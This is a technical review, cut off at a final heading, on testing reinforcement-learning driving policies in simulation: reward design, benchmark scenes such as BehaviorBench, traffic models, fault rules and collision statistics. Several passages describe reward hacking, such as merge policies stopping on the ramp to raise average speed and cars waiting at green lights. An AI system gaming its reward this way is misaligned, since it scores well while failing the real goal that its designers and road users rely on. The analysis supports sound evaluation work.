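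When rewards are negative, a policy can score higher by ending the episode early with a crash, so highway-env rescales its rewards. One of the rewards that Knox and colleagues analysed, from a 2019 study of a simulated roundabout, deducts 0.1 points every tenth of a second and 10 points for a collision, so waiting ten seconds loses as many points as crashing. If an obstacle blocks the road for a whole 50-second episode, a car that waits loses 50 points, while a car that drives straight into it loses about 10. Abouelazm and colleagues chose not to penalise time-outs because a long wait at an intersection may be the right decision.

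At ten steps a second and a discount factor of 0.99, a 10-point penalty for a crash 20 seconds into an episode lowers the discounted return by only 1.3 points. A tester who compares returns therefore needs to know whether they are discounted. Knox and colleagues left discounting out of their calculations.

A reward that penalises only collisions gives a near miss the same score as a safe pass, as Abouelazm and colleagues noted in their 2024 review.

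### Rewarding habits instead of outcomes

Many designers add rewards for behaviour that usually goes with good driving, such as staying near the middle of the lane. This practice, called reward shaping, lets the policy learn before it has ever reached its destination, but the policy may then learn to favour that behaviour at the expense of the outcome.

Knox and colleagues found reward shaping in 13 of the 19 publications. Some reward functions encouraged overtaking, and others penalised lane changes or any steering away from straight ahead. A penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver. Delavari and colleagues describe reward functions that give a small positive reward for every step without a collision, so a car can accumulate reward by staying parked for the whole episode.

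Roach, a popular CARLA policy, shows how a sensible-looking reward term can fail. Its reward function gives the car points for matching a target speed, which is zero at a red light. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) trained policies with this reward in *CaRL*, and some learned to wait at green lights. The light would soon turn red again, and the car could then get points for standing still with no risk of a crash. Many of the policies eventually stopped doing this, but they still slowed down as they approached green lights.

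The same thing can happen at a merge. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) simulated cars joining a motorway from a ramp. The goal was short journey times, but the reward was the average speed of all the cars. Policies with small neural networks merged and slightly slowed traffic on the motorway, but policies with larger networks stopped on the ramp and never merged.

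When the reward is average speed, a policy can score higher by stopping a car on the ramp than by letting it merge. Suppose 20 cars are on the main road at 20 m/s and one is on the ramp. If the merge slows everyone to 18 m/s, the average is 18 m/s. If the ramp car stops and the others continue at 20 m/s, the average is 19 m/s, even though one car never arrives. A fault like this may not appear until someone trains a more capable policy, so a reward that worked with a small network needs to be checked again when the network grows. Researchers call such behaviour reward hacking, and they still use this merge to study it, as in *Correlated Proxies* (2024) and *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026). *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* describes another case, in which a policy used the oncoming lane to avoid a red-light penalty.

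Shaping can leave the best policy unchanged. In one method that ensures this, the designer gives every situation a score, such as one that rises as the car nears its destination, and adds each change in the score to the reward. A car that drives in a circle gains nothing overall from these additions. If every possible ending has the same score, they sum to the same total over an episode whatever the car does, so they can guide learning without favouring any policy. (With discounting, the designer multiplies each new score by the discount factor before subtracting the old one.) Knox and colleagues closely studied ten rewards, eight of which included shaping. None of the eight publications separated the shaping terms from the real objective or offered a guarantee that shaping left the best policy unchanged.

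### Reward as a training tool

A designer could reply that the reward is for training the policy, and that other measures can judge the result. Training does need a collision penalty milder than a realistic one, because an untrained policy crashes constantly. Under a realistic penalty, its best option at first is to stay parked, and it may never learn to do anything else.

In *DriveVLM-RL* (2026), a policy trained with a simple collision penalty had a collision rate of 0.083 but moved only about 14 m per episode. A policy trained with a weighted-sum reward that included speed was the fastest of those compared, at 25 km/h, but had a collision rate of 0.293. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small collision penalty and raising it to its proper value as the policy improves. The final reward would then reflect the risk that people accept.

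Jaeger and colleagues make the case for a much simpler reward. Their policy, CaRL, earns points only for completing the route:

reward = share of the route covered in this step × soft penalties − final penalty

The route is worth 100 points in total. The soft penalties multiply the points by a factor between 0 and 1 when, for example, the car exceeds the speed limit. A collision or a red-light violation ends the episode and subtracts 1 more point. Because the total is limited, the car cannot keep earning points by waiting at lights. The formula also lets the policy choose its own lane and speed.

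The researchers compared this simple reward with Roach's using CARLA's driving score, which multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a factor that falls with every infraction. They also varied the mini-batch size, the number of simulated steps used for each update of the network. With 256 steps, Roach's reward gave a score of 34 and the simple reward 21. With 1,024 steps, the score fell to 2 for Roach's reward and rose to 38 for the simple one. Larger batches let the researchers spread training over many simulators, and with 300 million steps of training and several other changes, CaRL reached 64. A rule-based planner with advance information about the test scenarios scored 73.

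This is good evidence that a simple reward can train a better driver, at least in simulation and with the researchers' learning method, but it does not show that the return measures safety well. On the stated figures, a CaRL car that crashes halfway gets 49 points (50 − 1), while a parked car gets 0. The reward therefore fails Knox and colleagues' first check. The driving score fails it too, because a car that never moves gets 0 for route completion.

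A simple reward does not always produce the highest benchmark score. On the nuPlan benchmark, Jaeger and colleagues replaced the soft penalties for speed, comfort and closeness with a weighted sum that matched nuPlan's own scoring. This change and twice as much training together raised the score by about 2.5 points. In early CARLA experiments, however, the same kind of reward made the policy worse, because a stationary car could collect most of the points.

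### What the return is still good for

The return is useful for monitoring a training run, because something has probably gone wrong if it stops rising or suddenly falls. It can also compare two learning methods if both use the same reward, scenarios, time limit and discounting. Even then, the comparison may be unfair if the designer adjusted the reward to suit one method. All eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had tuned their rewards by trial and error.

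Reporting the return beside the outcomes can also help to explain a failure. Suppose a policy cuts in too late at a merge and hits the car behind. The tester can edit the episode as little as possible so that the policy's car waits for the next gap, then calculate the return of both versions. If the safe version scores higher, the reward ranks the two correctly and the policy has not learned to maximise it, so more training or a better learning method may help. If the crash scores higher, further training is likely to make the problem worse, and the designer has to change the reward. Only three of the eight publications with shaped rewards reported the return, so readers of the other five had little evidence for telling a bad reward from bad training.

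This kind of diagnosis requires the full reward formula, the discount factor, the length of a step and the conditions that end an episode. Only one of the ten publications that Knox and colleagues studied closely reported all four. Someone must also judge which trip is better. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) extends the idea to many comparisons by measuring how closely a reward's rankings agree with a person's. The result is only as reliable as that person's preferences.

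## Choosing the test scenarios and the other drivers

A collision rate describes a policy only in the situations tested. The tester chooses the road layout, traffic density, starting positions and speeds, maps, and the model that drives the other cars. This traffic model can greatly affect the collision rate. In one benchmark, the same policy in the same 1,000 scenes caused a collision in 0.5% of tests with one kind of traffic and in 21.2% with another.

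### Road layout

Schester and Ortiz found that merges on ramps of different lengths can differ greatly in difficulty, so a merge result means little without the ramp length. For an intersection, the tester should report the number of lanes to cross, the view from the stop line and the priority rules.

The simulator may also leave out part of the layout. BehaviorBench, a benchmark from May 2026, has no traffic lights or stop signs and removes vehicles once they reach their goals. It can test whether a policy gets through other traffic, but not whether the policy obeys a signal.

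### What "dense" means

Researchers measure density in ways that are hard to compare. Tabrizian and colleagues used flow, up to nearly 1,500 vehicles per hour in each lane, and Isele used the average gap between cars. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* counts vehicles in an area, with 32 in a 200 m square and at least 15 m between any two. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, describe Gigaflow, a simulator with up to 150 vehicles on each map. That many vehicles would average one every 27 m on the smallest map, which has 4 km of lanes, and one every 267 m on the largest, which has 40 km. A density of "50% of the maximum" is also hard to interpret unless the paper states the maximum.

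Flow can be especially misleading because it equals density multiplied by speed, so slow, dense traffic can have the same flow as fast, sparse traffic. In the CARLA merge test with realistic dense traffic, about 1,310 vehicles an hour passed in the lane beside the ramp. They moved at 6.6 m/s with average gaps of 13 m, but a safe merge needed 22 m, so the ego vehicle usually needed another driver to make room. At the same flow but 30 m/s, the average gap would be 77 m and a merge would need 69 m with the textbook IDM values, so the ego vehicle would not usually need that help.

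A more useful number is the average gap divided by the gap the ego vehicle needs. This gap ratio is 1.1 in the fast lane and 0.6 in the slow lane. It also works at intersections if the tester measures gaps in seconds and divides by the time the ego vehicle takes to clear the intersection.

To let others reproduce the traffic, a tester should report the following for each lane or stream:

- the average speed, the flow per hour and the number of vehicles per kilometre
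- the spread of the gaps as well as their average, since one long gap may be all the car needs
- vehicle lengths, and whether the count includes parked cars
- whether new vehicles keep arriving during the episode
- every parameter of the traffic model, with the simulator version and random seeds

The tester should measure speeds and gaps during the test, because a simulator may be unable to add all the requested cars to a full road. The settings can therefore overstate the actual density in the simulation.

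### Starting positions and speeds

Many papers filter their starting states, which can make a test much easier. *Markov Potential Game and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Yan and Liu, 2026) simulates a motorway merge with one car on the ramp and eight in the target lane. Its starting states must have at least 7 m between successive cars and a time to collision of at least 4 seconds, which is how long two vehicles would take to touch if both kept their speed and direction.

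Under these rules, a car 7 m behind another can be closing on it at no more than 1.75 m/s. If the car ahead held its speed, the following car could avoid contact by braking at about 0.2 m/s², which passengers would barely notice. Since the traffic starts out this calm, almost all the difficulty in this test must come from the merge itself. Yan and Liu did spread their starting states across the whole permitted range, which lowers the risk of missing an isolated failure like the one Schester and Ortiz found on their longest ramp.

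Some test scenes start in an impossible state. When Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested their policy in Waymax, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes, and in 42% of those collisions the car overlapped another road user, typically a pedestrian, at the start. A tester should use a fixed rule to remove such scenes before the test, apply it to every policy and report how many scenes the rule removed. Removing scenes afterwards makes it tempting to discard failures that a better policy would have avoided.

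### Maps the policy has not seen

A policy can learn the roads it trains on, so it needs to be tested on others. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained policies by self-play on different numbers of scenes from Waymo's recordings, each with its own small map. They then tested the policies on 200 difficult scenes held out of training, with replayed human traffic. A policy trained on 10 scenes caused a collision in 46.2% of tests. The rate fell to 7.6% with 1,000 training scenes and 4.1% with 10,000, but did not improve further with 50,000 (4.9%).

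The variety of road shapes matters as well as the number of maps. Gigaflow has only eight maps, with 136 km of road in total, but it randomly stretches, skews and mirrors them. Its policy later did well on maps of real cities. The policies in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* trained on 436 km of lanes in Tartu, Estonia. In CARLA's towns, they sometimes stopped halfway through a tight turn that they had room to finish. The researchers suspect that the Tartu map had no turns like these.

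The tester should split the data by place. Two recordings of one junction on different days have the same lanes, so if one is in the training set and the other in the test set, the policy is not being tested on a new junction. The test set also stops being independent if the developers keep checking results on it while they adjust the policy.

### How BehaviorBench chooses its scenes

*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* introduced BehaviorBench partly because existing tests were too easy. On Val14, a widely used set of 1,118 nuPlan scenes, a rule-based planner called PDM scores 92 out of 100. PDM assumes that every other vehicle will hold its speed and direction for four seconds. It tries 15 versions of IDM driving, each with a different target speed, and carries out the best one, but it cannot change lanes. A test that such a planner nearly solves can hardly measure negotiation with other drivers.

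BehaviorBench starts from Waymo's nine-second recordings and gives each one an interactivity score between 0 and 1:

score = m × sum of [weight × min(amount / cap, 1)]

The multiplier m is 1 if the ego vehicle has to turn or change lanes to reach its goal, and 0.5 otherwise. The score has six components:

| Measured in the recording | Weight | Cap |
|---|---|---|
| Other road users whose paths cross the ego vehicle's path | 0.30 | 4 |
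| Time steps with a time to collision under 3 s | 0.20 | 60 (6 s) |
| Changes in acceleration, counted more when others are close | 0.15 | 60 |
| Changes in steering, counted the same way | 0.15 | 0.1 |
| Road users within 40 m at the start | 0.10 | 10 |
| Distance to the goal | 0.10 | 100 m |

Suppose a car is turning at a junction. Two other paths cross its own, its time to collision is under three seconds for a total of three seconds, eight road users are nearby and the goal is 60 m away. These four conditions add 0.15, 0.10, 0.08 and 0.06, respectively. The acceleration component, at half its cap, adds 0.075 and the steering component, at its cap, adds 0.15, bringing the score to 0.615. A car with the same numbers that drives straight on would score 0.31.

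The 1,000 highest-scoring scenes form the interactive set. Another 1,000, drawn at random from the same recordings, form the random set. The score does not depend on how any particular planner performs, which is an advantage over Test14-Hard. That older nuPlan set consists of scenes in which PDM did badly, so it puts PDM at a disadvantage.

However, the interactive set is not a congestion test. The number of nearby road users contributes at most a tenth of the score, and ten road users count the same as thirty. Two vehicles' paths can cross even if the vehicles reach the crossing point several seconds apart. The multiplier also gives more weight to scenes where the ego vehicle merges than to scenes where it stays in its lane and has to make room for another vehicle. To test congested merges, a tester would also have to select scenes by gap ratio.

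### One policy in eight kinds of traffic

BehaviorBench can run every scene with eight kinds of traffic:

- IDM vehicles
- copies of a self-play policy trained with a simple reward
- SMART, a network that imitates recorded human driving
- log replay
- aggressive, normal and cautious versions of a second self-play policy
- a mixture of these three styles

The three styles come from a single network that receives its reward weights as an input. The collision penalty is 0.2 for the aggressive style and 3 for the other two. The cautious style gets its goal reward only if it arrives at under 5 m/s. Pedestrians and cyclists always follow their recordings.

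A test scores zero if the ego vehicle causes a collision, leaves the road or does not reach its goal. Otherwise, the score depends on comfort and on how well the car keeps to its lane. The table compares the simple-reward self-play policy with PDM on the interactive set:

| Traffic | Self-play score | PDM score | Self-play at-fault collisions | PDM at-fault collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of the self-play policy | 59.5 | 29.1 | 0.5% | 0.9% |
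| Aggressive | 58.4 | 34.0 | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Normal | 54.1 | 29.6 | 3.4% | 0.7% |
| Mixed styles | 51.5 | 24.6 | 3.1% | 1.1% |
| SMART | 48.5 | 30.4 | 4.6% | 1.0% |
| IDM | 46.7 | 24.0 | 4.0% | 1.7% |
| Cautious | 44.3 | 16.5 | 5.9% | 1.0% |
| Log replay | 38.8 | 20.6 | 21.2% | 3.1% |

The self-play policy did best when copies of it drove the other cars. In IDM traffic, which is predictable and leaves generous gaps, it caused eight times as many collisions. Cautious traffic was much more dangerous for it than aggressive traffic, perhaps because the aggressive drivers behaved more like the policy. A tester who adds only aggressive drivers to make a test harder could miss this weakness.

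Replayed cars do not react to the ego vehicle, and BehaviorBench counts a collision as the ego vehicle's fault if it runs into a moving car ahead, even one that has just cut in. Some of the collisions behind the 21.2% replay figure may therefore have been very hard to avoid. But PDM faced the same replayed cars and caused collisions in only 3.1% of tests, so replay alone does not explain the result.

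On the random set, the ranking reverses. PDM beats the self-play policy in all eight kinds of traffic, for example by 63.7 to 58.8 among IDM vehicles. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* attributes this to PDM's conservative driving, which suits routine scenes but fails when the car has to negotiate. In IDM traffic, though, the self-play policy reached its goal in 92% of tests and PDM in 68%, with similar rates of at-fault collisions. PDM still scored higher overall because it drove more smoothly and kept to its lane.

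On the interactive set, PDM reached its goal in only 25% of tests in IDM traffic, against 80% for the self-play policy. The self-play policy therefore ranked higher, even though it kept to its lane less well and caused more than twice as many collisions. PDM would rank first on both sets if collisions were the only measure.

The researchers also built a hybrid that uses PDM unless all 15 of PDM's options fail. In that case, it simulates each of the self-play policy's eight most likely actions for one second and picks the best. The hybrid beat both planners in nearly every combination and cut at-fault collisions in interactive IDM traffic to 0.5%, though the rate was still 14.6% with log replay.

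### Why more training did not close the gap

The self-play policy trained for 100 billion steps, or more than 300 years of driving. The researchers tested versions saved throughout that training. Every version had an at-fault collision rate close to zero when driving among copies of itself. In IDM traffic, the rate was about ten times higher throughout training and did not fall steadily. A longer reward formula with terms for comfort and lane-keeping widened the gap.

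In self-play, the policy trains only with copies of itself. If those copies always brake when another car starts to cut in front, the policy learns that cutting in is safe, and later merges reinforce this. Once the copies rarely collide, training includes few mistakes that could correct the habit. An IDM driver responds only to the vehicle directly ahead in its lane, so it may not brake until the policy's car has already moved over. More self-play is unlikely to fix this, but training with more varied drivers might.

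### Which traffic is most realistic

*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* also rated the traffic models with a standard realism score, which measures how closely simulated movements match recorded ones. On the interactive set, the recordings scored 0.80 and random driving 0.41. SMART came closest to the recordings, at 0.74. IDM scored 0.67, the three driving styles between 0.65 and 0.68, and the simple-reward self-play policy 0.64. The self-play policy therefore got its best driving score in traffic from the least realistic of these models.

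IDM's score, which may seem high for a formula from 2000, comes mostly from staying on the road and keeping a reasonable distance from others. IDM was much weaker on speed and acceleration, where it scored 0.25 and the recordings scored 0.50.

Testing against a realistic traffic model alone may not be enough. In the realism test, one model drives every vehicle, so the score does not measure how the traffic would react to an ego vehicle that drives strangely. Realistic driving can also be unsafe. In the study by Cornelisse and colleagues, a version of SMART had the highest realism score but caused more collisions among replayed humans than the best self-play policies did. SMART is a good choice for one set of drivers in a test, but other sets should contain drivers who are rarer in the recordings.

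### Gigaflow and randomised rewards

Gigaflow is the strongest evidence that self-play can produce a policy that copes with unfamiliar drivers. One network drives every vehicle and receives that vehicle's reward weights as an input, as with BehaviorBench's three styles. Gigaflow draws new weights for each vehicle during training, so some drive cautiously, others are likely to run red lights, and a few will drive against traffic. The policy receives only the weights of the vehicle it is driving, so it has to handle all these kinds of drivers without being told which is which. Training covered 1.6 billion km.

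When Cusumano-Towner and colleagues had the same policy drive every car, it went more than 3 million km, or 17.5 years of driving, between incidents. For this test they set all the vehicles to put safety first, reduced the random disturbances to their movements and let the policy make decisions more often than in training. The distance and time imply an average speed of only about 20 km/h. The researchers compare the result with roughly 829,000 km between police-reported crashes for American drivers, and 24,800 km between crashes in a study of San Francisco. Those people were driving among distracted, impatient and sometimes drunk strangers, none of whom were in the simulation, so the test shows only that the policy can drive safely among careful copies of itself.

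The tests with other traffic are more informative. The policy beat the previous best results in CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax without training on any of them. The researchers examined its 187 Waymax collisions and judged that the policy had caused only five avoidable ones. In nuPlan it had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenes, and they attributed all 15 to faulty starting states, sensor noise or other road users. The researchers assigned the blame themselves, so an independent check would be useful. The other drivers were also less varied than one might expect from three benchmarks, because variants of the IDM drove the other cars in nuPlan and Waymax, and CARLA's vehicles followed rules too.

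*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* credits randomised rewards with narrowing the gap between familiar and unfamiliar traffic, but it did not test Gigaflow's policy, which is not public. *SHRED* (2026) points out that the variety in Gigaflow's traffic is limited because all road users move according to the same equations and receive their goals in the same way. A simulated pedestrian therefore behaves more like a small car than like a person on foot.

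*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* describes an attempt to build a system like Gigaflow, but its policies had driving scores of about 30 on a set of CARLA routes where Gigaflow's policy scored 93. In some tests, the policy pulled out to pass a vehicle while another was coming towards it. Both cars braked in time, and then neither moved again. CARLA controlled the oncoming car, and a copy of the policy might have backed off instead. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the traffic, because the networks were also about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's and had far less training, on a different map.

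### Adding a little human data

Cornelisse and colleagues tried to make self-play more compatible with people by adding a small amount of recorded driving. They trained a network to imitate 30 minutes of human driving, taken from 200 Waymo scenes. They then trained a second network by self-play for 20 billion steps, with a penalty that grew as its choices became less like the first network's. Apart from this penalty, the reward was 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road.

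On 10,000 held-out scenes with replayed human traffic, at-fault collisions fell from 2.1% with pure self-play to 0.7% when self-play was combined with imitation. Collisions among copies of the policy also fell, from 1.0% to 0.2%. The imitator alone completed only 37% of replay scenes without colliding or leaving the road, so the improvement came from combining the two methods.

However, the policy left the road more often, in 1.4% of replay tests instead of 0.6%, and its average episode lasted 6.4 seconds instead of 3.8. The policy trained by pure self-play drove much faster than people do, so part of the safety improvement may come from slowing down. Slowing down could itself be the human habit that matters most in this test.

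The benefit was also smaller in IDM traffic. On the 200 difficult scenes, 30 minutes of human data reduced at-fault collisions from 4.9% to 2.6% in traffic replayed from human drivers, but only from 3.8% to 2.8% in IDM traffic. With three hours of data, the IDM figure was 3.6%, barely below the 3.8% with none. These rates are not comparable with BehaviorBench's because the two studies use different scenes and different rules for assigning blame.

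*SPACeR* (2025) uses a similar method with a much larger model of human driving. According to Cornelisse and colleagues, that model learned from all 500,000 of Waymo's training scenes, and the self-play included replayed pedestrians and cyclists. This makes it harder to tell how much of the improvement came from the human-driving model and how much came from practice around those pedestrians and cyclists.

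Another experiment by Cornelisse and colleagues shows why a replay test is not enough by itself. They trained some policies entirely in replayed traffic, so the policies learned to drive among vehicles that never react. These policies caused collisions in only 0.2–0.3% of replay tests, fewer than any of the self-play policies, but in 0.8–1.2% of tests among copies of themselves.

### Merge tests with different opponents

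In 2020, Bouton and colleagues varied the other drivers at merges by training merging policies level by level. Drivers at the lowest level follow a fixed rule, and each new policy learns to drive among drivers from the levels below it, so the final policy has trained with several kinds of driver. *Autonomous vehicle decision and control through reinforcement learning with traffic flow randomization* (2024) describes a simpler approach that randomly varies SUMO's car-following and lane-changing parameters during training.

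More recently, Yan and Liu tested one merge policy with several opponents. They designed the rewards so that whenever one car improved its return, a shared quantity rose by the same amount. Training could then raise this quantity and settle at a Nash equilibrium. They tested the trained policy in 500 starting states with three kinds of traffic and averaged the results over five training runs. For comparison, they trained another policy alone in IDM traffic with the same reward.

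| Traffic in the target lane | Collisions per 500, trained together | Collisions per 500, trained alone |
|---|---|---|
| The jointly trained policy | 0 | 0 |
| IDM | 0 | 0 |
| Constant speed, no reaction | 15.4 | 15.6 |

Neither policy collided in the first two kinds of traffic that Yan and Liu tested, but both collided in about 3% of tests with constant-speed cars, which behave like distracted drivers. Training the cars together did not clearly reduce collisions in these tests. Some of the crashes may have been unavoidable, and Yan and Liu do not compare the results with those of an ideal controller.

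The test in the first row was also easy. The ego vehicle's minimum distance to another car averaged 41 m when the jointly trained policy drove all the cars, compared with 14 m in IDM traffic. The jointly trained cars had evidently opened very large gaps for one another, so we can learn little about congestion from their merges.

The policies differed more on recorded traffic. Yan and Liu had each policy replace a human driver in 100 merges recorded on Interstate 80 in California. The jointly trained policy and the human drivers had no collisions, while the policy trained alone averaged 3.6. With only 100 merges, the jointly trained policy's true collision rate could still be a few per cent.

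### A test grid

A tester can combine these choices in a grid of four layouts, three densities and six kinds of traffic. The first table sets the density by gap ratio. The needed gaps are examples, and the tester should calculate them for the actual vehicle, road and speed.

| Layout | Needed gap | Light (ratio 2) | Dense (ratio 1) | Congested (ratio 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-ramp merge at 15 m/s | 39 m | 78 m | 39 m | 23 m |
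| Unprotected turn | 5 s | 10 s | 5 s | 3 s |
| Unsignalled crossing | 4 s | 8 s | 4 s | 2.4 s |
| Roundabout entry | 4 s | 8 s | 4 s | 2.4 s |

The tester then runs each of these 12 conditions with the following traffic:

| Traffic | Reacts to the ego vehicle? | Weakness it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The traffic used in training | Usually | Training that has not worked even in familiar conditions |
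| IDM with at least two sets of parameters | Yes | Reliance on one following distance or braking rate |
| A mixture of styles, from very cautious to unwilling to yield | Yes | Reliance on others to give way or to keep moving |
| A model that imitates recorded drivers | Yes | Trouble with human spacing and speed |
| Log replay | No | Reliance on others to react |
| Constant speed | No | Reliance on others to brake in an emergency |

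At least two of these must be new to the policy, one that reacts and one that does not. New means that the developers did not use it to train the policy, adjust its settings or choose which saved version to test. For example, IDM traffic is new to a policy trained purely by self-play, but not to one trained in highway-env's default traffic.

In log replay, the tester cannot change the traffic density without changing the recording, but can measure the gap ratio in each recording and assign that recording to the nearest column. If no recordings are congested enough for a column, that cell should stay empty in the published results.

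Each cell needs its own starting states, spread over the full range of offsets and speeds, on roads the policy has not seen. Running 1,000 one-minute episodes in each of the grid's 72 cells takes 1,200 hours of simulated driving, which is little for a fast object-level simulator but may be too much for one that renders camera images. If the tester has to cut some cells, those with light traffic should go first, because a policy can pass them without ever needing another driver to make room.

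## Counting collisions over enough trials

Two testers can watch the same 1,000 merges and report very different collision rates because they use different denominators or blame different drivers. Even when they agree on both, 1,000 merges may contain too few collisions to support a conclusion.

### How an episode ends

Nearly every episode ends in success, a collision, leaving the road or running out of time. In a success, the ego vehicle reaches its goal within the time limit without hitting anything or leaving the road. If the tester records whichever event came first, the four percentages add up to 100.

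Definitions of success vary most in simulators where a car can drive on after a collision. Cornelisse and colleagues report a completion rate, which counts every car that gets within 2 m of its goal, and a stricter score, which excludes cars that hit something or left the road on the way. According to *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, BehaviorBench also sets a maximum speed at the goal, so a car that passes the goal too fast does not succeed.

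A results table should list time-outs separately from completed merges and crashes. Suppose a policy attempts 1,000 merges, completes 594, times out in 400 and crashes in 6. It crashed in 0.6% of all attempts, but in 1% of the attempts that ended in a merge or a crash. With a longer time limit, some of the time-outs would become merges and some might become crashes, so the tester should publish the limit too.

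### Per crossing, per hour or per kilometre

Suppose two policies each make 1,000 crossings of a 50 m junction. One crosses quickly, and the other spends a long time edging forward and stopping.

| | Brisk policy | Slow policy |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per crossing | 20 s | 120 s |
| Collisions | 5 | 10 |
| Collisions per crossing | 0.5% | 1% |
| Collisions per km | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Collisions per hour | 0.9 | 0.3 |

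The slow policy crashes twice as often per crossing but only a third as often per hour, because it spends most of its time standing still. Collisions per kilometre can also mislead. Adding 2 km of empty road to each episode would reduce that rate to about a fortieth of its value, although the policy would be no better at crossing.

*DriveVLM-RL* reports training results for 12 policies. The one with the lowest collision rate, both per episode (2.4%) and per 1,000 time steps (0.19), averaged only 1.5 km/h and had 42.7 collisions per kilometre. Another policy collided in 93% of its episodes, the highest share, but had the fewest collisions per kilometre (0.81) because its episodes averaged nearly 1.3 km.

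The figure of 42.7 is odd. If 2.4% of episodes end in a collision and the average episode covers 53 m, the slow policy should have about 0.45 collisions per kilometre. The same calculation gives 0.72 for the other policy, which reverses the ranking. The researchers may have averaged the rates for each episode. A car that crashes after 5 m has a rate of 200 collisions per kilometre, and a few episodes like that can dominate the average. Dividing total collisions by total kilometres is safer.

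In self-play, Cornelisse and colleagues average collision rates over cars. If two of the ten cars in a scene hit each other, the collision rate is 20% per car but 100% per scene.

A tester can also divide collisions by the number of conflicts, meaning crossings in which another vehicle was about to use the same patch of road. If 200 of 1,000 crossings involve a conflict and four end in a collision, the rate is 0.4% per crossing and 2% per conflict. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between coping with a dangerous situation and staying out of it. The rate per conflict measures only how well the policy copes. A policy that provokes many conflicts and escapes from most of them can score well, so testers need to report the rate per crossing too.

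### Who caused the collision

In log replay, a recorded car may run into the back of an ego vehicle that has stopped for a pedestrian. Benchmarks therefore count at-fault collisions separately, using geometric rules that a program can apply to thousands of episodes. *V-Max* (2025) lists the rules of the nuPlan benchmark. The ego vehicle is always at fault if it hits a stopped vehicle and never at fault if it is stationary itself. It is also at fault if it occupies more than one lane. In other cases, it is at fault if its front bumper made contact but not if its rear bumper did.

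*Towards learning-based planning* (2024) describes nuPlan's scoring rules. One at-fault collision with a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian reduces the score for the scenario to zero, but a collision that is not at fault does not affect the score.

The rules for assigning fault can hide one of the most likely failures at a merge. Suppose the ego vehicle cuts in 5 m ahead of a car travelling 5 m/s faster, and that car hits it from behind a second later. Under BehaviorBench's version of the rules, the ego vehicle is at fault if it is still drifting sideways across two lanes, but not if it has just straightened up, even though the policy has driven equally badly in both cases. This matters especially in IDM traffic, where drivers can brake so hard that a collision from behind suggests a very late cut-in.

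BehaviorBench also counts a side impact as the ego vehicle's fault only if that vehicle appears to be changing lanes. Cornelisse and colleagues assign fault only if the other vehicle is in front and the ego vehicle is moving towards it. A policy that drives straight across a main road, or stops halfway, and is hit in the side could therefore escape blame in both studies.

A different problem is that judging fault by right of way can hide avoidable collisions. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Autoware, an open-source driving system, in a simulated copy of a Michigan test track. On roundabouts, Autoware did not slow down for drivers forcing their way in, and reacted only once they were in its path. In a set of tests on this situation, 46% of runs ended in a collision. The researchers deliberately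 chose many risky cases, so the rate on a real road would be much lower. Autoware had priority, so a tester who counted only right-of-way violations would leave these collisions out, even though a more cautious driver could have avoided some of them.

Results should give the total number of collisions first, followed by the at-fault number, the rule used to assign fault, and the split between front, side and rear impacts. If a new version of a policy has half as many at-fault collisions but the same total, other vehicles are hitting it more often.

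### What a clean record allows

If a policy has a probability p of crashing in each episode, the chance of no crashes in n episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.6% and n = 500, this is about 5%. A policy with no crashes in 500 episodes, like Yan and Liu's in IDM traffic, could therefore have a true crash rate as high as about 0.6%, or one in every 170 merges, at 95% confidence. This upper limit is approximately 3/n, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 collision-free episodes, and below 0.01% takes about 30,000.

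These limits assume that the episodes are independent and represent the situations the tester cares about. Running one scenario 500 times with small changes provides little evidence about any other scenario.

Once a test has recorded some crashes, the crash rate needs a confidence interval. For the brisk policy's 5 crashes in 1,000 crossings, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.16% to 1.16%. For the slow policy's 10, it runs from 0.48% to 1.83%. If the two policies were equally dangerous, chance alone would split 15 crashes at least this unevenly about 30% of the time. The table is therefore weak evidence that the slow policy is worse, whichever denominator the tester uses.

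### Telling two policies apart

The number of episodes needed to compare two policies is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the true collision rates and n is the number of episodes for each policy. The 1.96 keeps the chance of finding a difference that does not exist at 5%. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, which is the chance of detecting a difference that does exist. For rates of 1% and 0.5%, the formula gives about 4,700 episodes per policy. With only 1,000 each, the chance of detecting the difference is about 25%.

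With 1,000 episodes in each cell of the test grid, a tester can detect only large differences in collision rate, such as 1% versus 2.7%. The tester has to combine cells to detect smaller ones.

Running both policies on the same scenarios can greatly reduce the number of scenarios needed. Some scenarios are hard for any policy, and crashes in scenarios where both policies crash don't show which is better, so the comparison depends on the scenarios where only one crashes. Suppose policy A crashes in 1% of scenarios and policy B in 0.5%, and A also crashes in four-fifths of the scenarios where B does. Then only A crashes in 0.6% of scenarios, and only B in 0.1%. About 2,200 scenarios are then enough, and a typical test of that size would have 13 crashes by A alone and two by B alone. If A crashed in every scenario where B did, about 1,600 would be enough.

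The saving disappears if the two policies crash in unrelated scenarios, so both need to be tested with the same starting positions, simulated drivers and random numbers. Even then, their episodes will diverge once the policies act differently and the traffic responds.

### One training run is not enough

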